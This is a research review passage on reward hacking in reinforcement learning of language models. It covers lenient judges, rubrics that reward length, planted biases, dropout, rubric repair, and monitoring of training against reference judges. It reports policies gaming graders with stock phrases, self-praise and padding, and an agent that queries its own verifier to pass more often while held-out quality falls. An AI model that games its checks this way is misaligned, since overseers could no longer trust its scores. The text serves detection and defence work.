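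The exploitation rate is a share, so it also rises if real improvements become rarer while the judge's random mistakes stay as frequent. This could explain part of the rise from 39% to 65%. The decline on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics and a different grader, is better evidence that the policy got worse.

### Three kinds of lenient verdict

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs. In 36% of them, the judge passed a compound criterion that the response only partly met. For instance, a criterion might require an answer to state that nursemaid's elbow is uncommon after age 5 and very rare after age 7, but the judge would pass an answer that included only the first point. In another 35%, the judge counted implied content as stated, as when an answer mentioned that toddlers are at risk and got credit for explaining why. The remaining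 29% were loose matches, such as an answer about fragile bones that passed a criterion about loose ligaments.

The judge's instructions already required it to fail a criterion unless the response met every part. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy apparently earned more and more credit through the same kinds of leniency rather than by finding new ones. Compound criteria are probably the easiest of the three to fix, because the rubric's author can split them.

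### The self-internalisation gap

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a stopping signal that needs no judge. Their self-internalisation gap compares the policy's normal behaviour with its behaviour when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, the policy receives a question together with its rubric and writes ten responses. A program then calculates how probable these responses are under the same policy with and without the rubric in its prompt:

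gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it.

If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. Its size is an estimate of the KL divergence per token (a word or part of a word) between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

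Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training. In all four runs, the gap's best point came within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. Across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the peak of the training judge's score.

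The comparison is useful because the responses written with the rubric in view stayed good. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel scored them at 0.75 to 0.83 throughout, about twice the policy's best score without the rubric. But the gap measures only how close the policy is to satisfying the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, even though those policies had a different kind of problem.

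### When the rubric is at fault

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy from the strong-judge run with the original model on 500 questions. When the panel members judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. When the same models judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. A lenient training judge can't explain this, because the panel itself applied the rubric. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

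| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. About 90% of their weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% to the absence of something, such as a false statement. During training, the average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses that met more presence criteria also contained more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them, so the extra errors probably came from making more claims overall. This evidence is correlational,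 as the researchers did not train a policy on reweighted rubrics to test the explanation.

The judgment without a rubric wasn't neutral either, because the judges were instructed to rate conciseness and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This counts against a policy that has learned to be thorough. No human experts took part in this comparison. On HealthBench questions, the result was much closer. Judges without the rubric preferred the original in 57% of the cases with a clear winner, and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

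A stronger judge reduced the harm but didn't remove it. In science, overall quality fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

Rubrics can reward bad answers even before any training. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026, *ImpossibleRubrics*) had language models write rubrics for questions that the supplied documents can't answer. One question requires the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no prevention trials. One generated rubric gave an answer of "0.0%" full marks on one criterion, as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the documents don't support any figure scored 36.

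For each rubric, another model tried to write a high-scoring answer, whether or not it was honest. An unsupported answer matched or beat the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which of eleven models had written the rubrics. The model writing these answers could read the rubric, which a policy in training normally can't, so the figures don't show how often training would produce such answers. The figures also depend on which model judges whether an answer is unsupported. For one fixed set of 45 answers, the rate was 33%, 67% or 76% with three different judges.

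### If the panel has the same blind spots

Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel and both training judges against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for passes and for fails). The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong judge scored 80.2 and 80.1. The panel was therefore hardly better, by the experts' labels, than the strong judge it was supposed to check. Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how high any grader can score.

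If the policy finds a kind of answer that wrongly passes with both the training judge and one panel member, the exploitation rate misses it, because the rate counts only answers that the whole panel rejects. If the answer wrongly passes with the whole panel, the panel's reward rises too, and gaming looks the same as progress. The low rates with the strong judge are therefore the least reassuring, since that judge is the most like the panel. The growing divergence with the weak judge is firmer evidence, because leniency that the judge shares with the panel would only make the divergence smaller.

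Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. Three judges with the same correlation would be worth 1.7. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so judges may do better on clear-cut criteria. Still, a mistake that every judge makes will show up only if someone compares the verdicts with labels from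 people or an exact program.

### Planting a known bias

Another way to get a trustworthy reference is to add the flaw on purpose. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for any response with a chosen feature: certain words, a certain layout, a blessing or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the total and tracked the ordinary score separately. With four features and two datasets they had eight runs, and the policy exploited the bonus in six of them:

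| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

VerInstruct is an instruction-following dataset. The odds ratio compares a feature's odds of appearing in good and in bad responses during the first 60 steps. For self-praise it was 0.53, so the odds were about half as high in good responses as in bad ones. Features that were more common in good responses tended to spread early, presumably because training reinforced them along with the good work. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

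The harm varied by policy and benchmark. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without any bonus scored 47.4. The self-praising policy fell to 36.1, but the other two gamed policies scored 43.2 and 44.4, slightly above the untrained model. On an instruction-following benchmark, all three gamed policies did worse than the untrained model.

Because the researchers knew roughly when gaming had begun, they could test ways of detecting it. Their detector is an AI agent that reads the training logs but sees only the combined score. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses the trick, counts how often it occurs and narrows down the step at which its frequency rose sharply. Over the six runs, its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model behind it. Monitors that looked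 at each training step in isolation missed the gaming in three runs. All six runs contained gaming, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

### Dropping random criteria

A fixed rubric rewards the same habits at every training step, including superficial ones such as opening each answer with a tidy summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random share of the criteria at each step and calculates the reward from the rest. The rubrics have nearly 30 criteria on average, and at least three always remain. All responses to a question are scored on the same criteria, since GRPO compares them with each other.

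Dropout adds noise to the scores without changing, on average, which responses come out ahead. The noise is greatest for responses whose lead depends on one criterion. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

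They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge, and tested the policies on questions and rubrics from outside the training set. Without dropout, the reference score of an 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same responses climbed to 72%. The table shows average reference scores over steps 400 to 600, next to the highest score each policy reached without dropout:

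| Policy | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Peak without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In every row, training without dropout and stopping at the peak would have given a better policy than continuing to train with dropout, so the method is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop. The medical gains may be noise. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout, it scored 23.1, no better than without dropout. The science gains are larger and appear in all six comparisons.

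Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the responses in a group also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each one independently with 50% probability removes all three only one time in eight. Dropping near-duplicates together removes them half the time. This grouped dropout raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons that Yang, Guo and colleagues report, although independent dropout scored higher in an earlier pair of medical runs.

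### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, search for such omissions before training starts. For example, a generated rubric for a question about the capital of France may check only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia would get full marks.

In this method, a language model writes an answer that passes every criterion but fails the task. A quality judge that can't see the rubric confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A repair model then rewrites the rubric so that the flawed answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the new version keeps the other valid criteria. The cycle repeats up to seven times, or until three rounds in a row bring no change.

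The researchers measured how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Over nine test sets, the average was 70.1% for rubrics generated directly, 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for repaired rubrics. The last figure fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, with 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one benchmark.

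Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies on each kind of rubric. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On difficult HealthBench questions, which were very different from the training material, the 7-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 28.9 to 32.2 with repaired rubrics and to 29.6 with directly generated ones. The repaired rubrics also gave the best result on every measure that corrects for length or formatting, which the researchers treat as indirect evidence of less gaming.

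However, they did not compare the training score with a reference score over the course of a run. With 2,000 questions, batches of 128 and three passes through the data, training lasted only about 47 updates. The planted biases took at least 68 steps to take hold, and the medical policy in the dropout experiments declined only after about 240. Steps in different experiments aren't strictly comparable, but these runs may have ended before gaming could appear. The same language model also wrote the flawed answers, judged them, repaired the rubric and reviewed the repair, so a flaw that this model can't recognise would remain after every round.

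## Detecting during a run that the score no longer tracks correctness

Developers can't repair a rubric flaw before training if nobody has noticed it, and a policy may only begin to exploit the flaw after hundreds of steps. They can't detect this from the check's score alone, because the score rises whether the policy improves or learns to exploit the check. They therefore need a second measurement of the same outputs that isn't used in training.

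### Scoring the same outputs twice

Before training, the developer sets aside some problems and decides how to get reference labels for the solutions. At each checkpoint, the policy attempts these problems, and the developer scores every solution with both the check and the reference and plots the two averages. Both scores must come from the same outputs. If the check's score comes from the training problems and the reference score from new ones, the two averages can also diverge because the policy has memorised its training problems.

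In the rubric-dropout experiments, Yang and colleagues followed this procedure every 20 steps. Their reference judge cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so they used it only for periodic tests, not for the reward. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, the gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. The researchers also recorded which criteria the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected. At step 600, at most 3.1% of criteria were credited by the reference judge but rejected by the training judge, so nearly all of the gap came from criteria that only the training judge credited.

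Checkpoints need to be fairly close together because gaming can develop quickly. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a rubric reward, and in five of the six runs with gaming, the frequency of the exploited feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start of gaming.

Once the scores diverge, the exploitation rate or the rephrasing test can help show what the check is rewarding. For rubric rewards, the self-internalisation gap takes less compute than the reference tests and gives a signal between them.

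### A constant gap and curves that part

Yang and colleagues look for the check's score rising while the reference score falls, rather than for a large gap between the two. A lenient check scores higher than the reference throughout a run, even if the policy isn't exploiting it. A fixed bias like this can shift a curve up or down, but it can't make the two scores move in opposite directions.

Even a widening gap can occur without any change in the check's error rates. If a check accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, its pass rate is 0.3 + 0.6 × accuracy. If accuracy then falls from 57% to 47% for some other reason, the pass rate falls from 64.2% to 58.2%, and the gap grows from 7.2 to 11.2 points. If the pass rate rises while accuracy falls, however, at least one of the error rates must have changed, most likely because the policy now makes more of the mistakes that the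 check accepts.

### When the reference is wrong too

The reference judge's error rates can also change as the policy's style changes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a divergence alone can't rule this out, so they also examined the responses. Late in training, the policy wrote mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, so errors by the reference judge are unlikely to explain the falling score.

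Agreement between the check and the reference is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both may miss the same faults. One of the self-praising policies that Wang and colleagues trained scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, which a language model marks, compared with 8.5 for a policy trained without the planted bias. On IFBench, where a program checks whether instructions were followed, the self-praising policy scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the other policy. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge happens to favour some of the habits their policies learned.

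A panel of judges with shared errors can be less accurate than its best member. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time, while the majority vote of all nine was right only 77.7%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

If the reference judge is a commercial model, its provider may also update it during the run. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, checks for such updates by having the current judge re-score a fixed set of human-labelled outputs at regular intervals. Because the outputs and labels never change, a lasting shift in the judge's agreement with the labels must come from the judge. Li tested the method in 60 runs by replacing one Gemini model with another. In the main configuration, the method detected the change every time and never attributed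 it to the system that the judge was evaluating.

### How many labels a checkpoint needs

Suppose a policy's accuracy falls from 57% to 47% between two checkpoints. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power), using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics. An accuracy of p, measured on n independent labels, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the two checkpoints solve different problems, the squares of their standard errors add up. The true fall has to equal 2.8 standard errors of the difference, of which 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5% and 0.84 gives the 80% power. The number of labels at each checkpoint is therefore

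n = 2.8² × (0.57 × 0.43 + 0.47 × 0.53) / 0.10² ≈ 390.

Detecting a fall of five points would take about 1,550 labels per checkpoint. With 100 labels, the developer could reliably detect only falls of about 20 points or more. Errors in the reference also increase the number of labels needed. If the reference accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a fall of 10 points looks like a fall of 8, and detecting it takes about 610 labels.

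Testing both checkpoints on the same problems reduces the number of problems needed, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Suppose 15% of the problems go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right. The variance of the change per problem is 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10² = 0.19, compared with 0.49 for separate sets of problems, so about 150 problems are enough. If the target is a correct final answer, the developer can also skip every problem to which both checkpoints give the same answer, since such a problem can't contribute to a change in accuracy. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) use this shortcut in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*.

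As in an audit, several solutions to one problem are weaker evidence than the same number of solutions to different problems. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated without accounting for shared passages.

### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

A developer who tests every checkpoint and stops at the first statistically significant fall will often stop a healthy run. A common practice in industry is to repeat a significance test at the 5% level each time a new result arrives. When Li applied this practice to sequences of results in which nothing changed, it gave a false alarm in 75% of them.

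One simple correction is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of planned tests. With ten tests, the permitted rate for each is 0.5%, and the number of labels needed rises from 390 to about 660.

Comparing each checkpoint with the best one so far can also make accuracy seem to fall when it hasn't. If accuracy stays at 57% over ten checkpoints, each tested on 390 new problems, the luckiest one will appear to reach about 61%, and later ones will seem worse. Before acting on an apparent fall, the developer can label new solutions from both the apparent best checkpoint and the current one.

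The developer should also choose the thresholds before seeing the curves. Wang and colleagues date the start of gaming to the first step at which two signals are both above their thresholds. The signals are the gap between the rewards with and without the planted bonus, and the share of high-scoring outputs that contain the exploited feature. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds, and in one run the estimated start ranged from step 301 to step 443.

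Some tests let the developer look at the result after every label. Zhou and colleagues describe a family of them that works like betting. The developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that accuracy is still at least 57%. With a suitable stake, each wrong solution multiplies the money by 1.228 and each correct one multiplies it by 0.828. At an accuracy of exactly 57%, the average factor is

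0.43 × 1.228 + 0.57 × 0.828 = 1,

so the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If accuracy is really 47%, the money reaches 20 units after about 150 labels on average. This is fewer than 390 because the test compares one checkpoint with a fixed figure, not with another estimate.

Zhou and colleagues' own method uses four such bets to decide whether a new version is better, worse or about the same. A language-model judge predicts the outcome for every problem, and the method uses these predictions to choose which problems people label. A common alternative is to label mostly the problems on which the judge is unsure. In simulations, that approach needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. It rarely samples the judge's confident predictions, so each one sampled counts heavily, and the bets must stay small in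 case one of those predictions is wrong. Labelling confident cases is also useful for monitoring, because a trick that the judge reliably accepts will look like a confident pass.

### Rolling correlation and regret gap

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, use two numbers to summarise how the two curves relate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, with a reward based on the number of citations, legal terms and words in each response. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right, or whether there was an answer at all. A separate true reward, not used in training, was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

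The rolling correlation is the Pearson correlation between the proxy score and the true reward over a window of recent outputs. It is close to 1 if better answers consistently get higher scores, and close to 0 if the score has no linear relationship with correctness.

The regret gap compares how far the two averages have moved since the start:

regret gap = change in proxy score − α × change in true reward.

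Here α is the slope of the proxy score against the true reward during the first tenth of training, a period in which the method assumes the two still move together. If the score rises by two points for each point of true reward in that period, α is 2. If the score has later risen by 20 points since the start of training and the true reward by 4, the regret gap is 20 − 2 × 4 = 12.

At the end of the legal run, the rolling correlation was −0.02 and the regret gap was 1.10. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the policy had almost stopped giving answers. The share of responses with an answer in the required form had fallen from 90.0% to 10.9%.

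Leaving out the answer raised the reward because of a length limit. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but the program cut off every response at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. Because the prompt asked for the answer at the end, a policy that filled the available space earned more but had no room left for the answer. The researchers estimated that a bare "Answer: Yes" would have scored about −1.1, while the average response in the second half of training scored about 1.0.

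Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the policy learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of room. Because it answered only about 35 of the 320 questions, its accuracy on those (65.7%, compared with 55.6% before training) doesn't show whether its legal reasoning changed. The study also has only one training run.

Neither number would have been a good warning sign here. The correlation stayed near zero throughout the run because the reward never depended on correctness, so there was no drop to detect. The assumption behind α was doubtful for the same reason. The true reward also hid most of the collapse. Before training, 50% of the answers were right and 40% were wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of 0.035. Plotting accuracy with missing answers counted as failures would have made the problem obvious. On a smaller set of 84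 questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 33.3% at step 45 of 476.

The researchers also tried a score for how lawyerly a response looked. It depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was pushing up. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, and nearly all were wrong. They conclude that a monitoring score must not use the same features as the reward.

### When monitoring finds nothing

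If the check and the reference keep agreeing, the check may be robust, or the measurement may have been too coarse to show a problem. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests whether fine-tuning makes a model behave less safely. To calibrate the test, Kaplan first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. Kaplan then uses models trained on medical advice with a known share of harmful examples to measure how large a change the test can detect. When the test finds nothing, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed.

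To calibrate the monitoring of a check, a developer can add a known share of solutions that exploit the check to the sample and see whether its score diverges from the reference judge's. Kaplan argues that the judge's constant biases mostly cancel when comparing scores from before and after a change, unless the judge cannot detect any of the change.

A null result also applies only to the conditions of the test. One of Kaplan's models, which reasons before it answers, seemed unaffected even when three-quarters of the advice in its training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew.

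The run may also have been too short. Wang and colleagues suspect that two of their policies never exploited the planted bonus because the rewarded features were too rare to discover in the available steps.

### Measuring the pressure on a check

A check that barely affects the search hasn't really been under test, however long the run. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied this with an AI agent that designs machine-learning models and explains its choices. Their check tests each claim in the explanation. If the agent says that a certain input feature matters, a program removes the feature, retrains the model and measures how far its accuracy drops. Then

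rationale score = average over claims of max(0, accuracy − accuracy with the claim negated).

Suppose the agent makes eight claims. For three of them, negating the claim lowers accuracy by 0.04, and negating any of the other five changes nothing. The rationale score is 3 × 0.04 / 8 = 0.015.

The agent searches for designs that maximise accuracy + λ × rationale score. To measure how much the second term matters, Lee and colleagues define the pressure ratio

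ρ = average of (λ × rationale score) / standard deviation of accuracy,

taken over the designs in a run. If λ is 0.1, the average rationale score is 0.04 and accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.05, then ρ is 0.08.

They distinguish four ways in which such a check can fail:

| Failure | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | The program can't test any claim, or every drop is too small to distinguish from noise | Count how often the check returns its minimum value |
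| Too little pressure | The score hardly affects the search | Calculate ρ |
| Fewer claims | The agent leaves out claims that would lower the average | Raise λ and count the claims |
| Querying the check | The agent tests claims before it commits to them and keeps those that pass | Compare agents with and without access, using held-out data |

In the researchers' own system, the check returned its minimum value at most 9.3% of the time on any of six design tasks. But ρ was only 0.007 to 0.089, so the absence of gaming there is almost no evidence that the check is robust. ρ was low partly because a rule reduced λ when accuracy was low. On a credit-scoring task, this rule cut the average weight to about a third of its intended value.

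The score can still influence the design when ρ is low. Removing it from the objective would have changed the final design in 5 of 18 runs, although the new design would have had the same accuracy on the validation data. The system also used the score in a separate tie-break, which ρ doesn't include. On one task, classifying product descriptions, designs chosen with the score were less accurate on held-out data than designs chosen without it (0.675 against 0.794). Lee and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence that such a check can make results worse. But ρ was lowest on that task, so either the score had an influence that ρ doesn't measure or the difference was due to chance.

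A high ρ can also be misleading, because a score that gave every design the same large bonus would have a high ρ without affecting which design wins. It is therefore useful to count how often the score changes the final choice.

### Fewer claims, and access to the check

In the example with eight claims, the agent could raise its rationale score from 0.015 to 0.04 by stating only the three claims that matter, without changing the design. To test whether this would happen during search, Lee and colleagues raised λ until ρ reached 41.7 on one task and 63.7 on another. At the two highest settings of λ, the score changed the final choice in more than 70% of runs, sometimes lowering validation accuracy by about 0.2. Yet the number of claims showed no significant downward trend on any task. A different search method with roughly twice as many attempts gave the same result.

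The agent could shorten its lists. When the researchers explained the scoring rule and told it to state fewer claims, it stated 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six tasks and almost the same number on the other two.

Lee and colleagues attribute the null result largely to their set-up. The agent saw its scores but not its number of claims, and it had at most 38 attempts in which to notice a connection between the two. The program also tested some feature claims together, so leaving one out might not have changed the score. With three random seeds per setting, only a strong trend would have been statistically significant.

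Letting the agent query the check had a clearer effect. On the credit task, the share of tested claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the rationale score on held-out data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. A developer watching only the pass rate would have seen an improvement. The held-out score also fell by half or more on two other tasks, though the results varied widely between runs, and it barely changed on the remaining three.

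The scoring program may have caused part of the decline on the credit task. For designs with ten features or fewer, it capped the counted drop in accuracy at 0.02. This cap applied to all three final designs by agents with query access and to none by agents without it. The cap did not affect the product-description task, where designs used at least 40 features, but the confidence intervals there overlapped.

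All the experiments used one language model. Between two runs of the same configuration, the average number of claims on a task differed by up to 11.4%, and the held-out rationale score differed by a factor of up to 2.7.

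## Limiting how far the model can adapt to the check

When an agent could query its own check, it passed more often, but on some tasks it did worse on held-out data. Developers can rarely remove every flaw from a check, but they can limit how strongly it influences the policy and how much the policy learns about it. Scoring a solution by its worst step, randomly leaving out rubric criteria and penalising KL divergence all reduce the damage somewhat, but the reward still comes from the flawed check.

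### One probe in several roles

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used one probe in several ways. The task was Countdown, where a model has to combine three or four numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. A program can check the answer exactly. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on that program's verdicts, then fitted a probe to its activations at the end of its reasoning, just before it answers. The probe's AUROC on held-out problems was 0.98.

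Choosing the sample with the highest probe score out of 16 raised accuracy on 406 new problems from 54.9% for a single sample to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 percentage points. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain was 8.6 points.

The researchers then trained the small model for 100 steps with the probe's score as its only reward:

| Training step | Probe score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
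| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

A second run started from the model as it was before any reinforcement learning. Its accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.17, with most of the drop in the first 20 steps.

The probe had learned from solutions in which neatly structured reasoning often accompanied a correct answer. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven stock patterns, such as "step by step" and "therefore", each response contained. Under ordinary training, 15% of responses had at least three, and the correlation between the count and correctness was 0.32. After the second run, every response had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. One response began "Let me analyze this step by step" and then used the number 97 twice.

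They also argue that training changed the role of the probe's direction inside the model. Before the first run, pushing the activations along this direction affected accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction. Afterwards, accuracy was 25.3% with a push along the probe's direction, 17.0% with a random push and 23.7% with no push, so most of the difference between the two directions came from the random push lowering accuracy. With only about 100 test cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

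Training a policy against a monitor of its visible reasoning can make the monitor less informative. Similarly, the failure detectors for robots in *No Free Checker* (2026) lose some of their guarantees once a policy is trained against them.

### Multiplying by an exact verifier

In another design, the reward was the probe's score multiplied by the exact program's score, which was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong but readable one, and 0 if there was no readable answer. A wrong solution with a probe score of 0.99 received a reward of only 0.099, while a correct one with a probe score of 0.6 received 0.6. Stock phrases alone couldn't raise the reward above 0.1.

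This run did not collapse, so multiplication made the probe safe to include, but the probe was not clearly useful. The first answer in each response was correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% after training on the exact verdicts alone, and the difference was not significant when the researchers counted one response per problem.

The cap is imperfect because wrong answers still earn some reward. A correct solution with a probe score of 0.05 earns less than the wrong one above. The cap's effect also depends on the training algorithm. Yeung and Ramaswamy subtracted the average reward of the other samples in the group but didn't divide by the standard deviation. If all eight samples are wrong, and one has a probe score of 0.99 while the others have 0.1, the high-scoring sample's advantage is only 0.099 − 0.01 = 0.089. GRPO would rescale it to +2.65, as much as it gives a single correct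 solution among seven failures. Giving wrong answers a reward of exactly zero fixes both problems.

The researchers also used the probe as a filter during training. The model wrote eight samples, and only the four with the highest probe scores counted towards the update. The exact program supplied their rewards. Accuracy on the first answer was 59.8%, again not a significant gain. The average number of answers per response fell from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this as learning to commit early, but an average of 0.91 also means at least 9% of responses contained no answer.

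A last option is to use the probe as the baseline. Each sample keeps its exact reward, and the program subtracts the average probe score of the other samples in its group. A sample can't raise its own advantage by raising its own probe score, so in theory the policy gains nothing from stock phrases. An inaccurate probe could still make the updates noisier. The researchers wrote the code for this version but did not test it.

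They conclude that the probe is safer the less it directly contributes to the training signal. The exact verifier may be a simpler explanation for their results, since every training design that worked kept it and both runs that failed did without it. No run used the probe as a filter without exact rewards, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations. The experiments also cover only one task, and the training runs with the probe used only the smaller model.

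### Auditing part of the reward

If an exact program can label every output, a developer hardly needs the probe, but more often trustworthy labels are too expensive to collect for every output. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) considers how to use a limited number of labels during GRPO when a weak check gives the rewards and a stronger verifier can re-examine some of the passes. In three runs on programming problems, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first suppressed reward hacking with half the labels. In these groups, a false positive gets the largest advantage.

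The reward for a caught hack also affects whether training discourages it. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the only pass in a group of eight is a hack. Changing the hack's reward to 0 makes all eight rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group and the trick doesn't become less likely. Changing it to −1 exactly reverses the advantages, provided the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and makes the trick less likely. In general, if a pass earns a and a failure earns b, the reward that reverses the advantages is 2b − a.

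Hacks that no audit examines can still spread. In small simulations, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that the policy ended up hacking less often when audits covered a larger share of the wrong responses that the check accepted.

### Ensembles of checks

Without a stronger verifier, a developer can combine several weak ones. Coste and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, proposed this for learned reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three ways to combine the scores: take the mean, take the lowest, or lower the mean when the scorers disagree. Suppose three scorers mark a sound solution and a trick:

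| | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Trick | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.47 |

The trick scores higher than the sound solution under the mean, but lower under the two cautious rules. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experimental evidence that cautious rules can substantially reduce overoptimisation, especially when the scorers learned from noisy labels.

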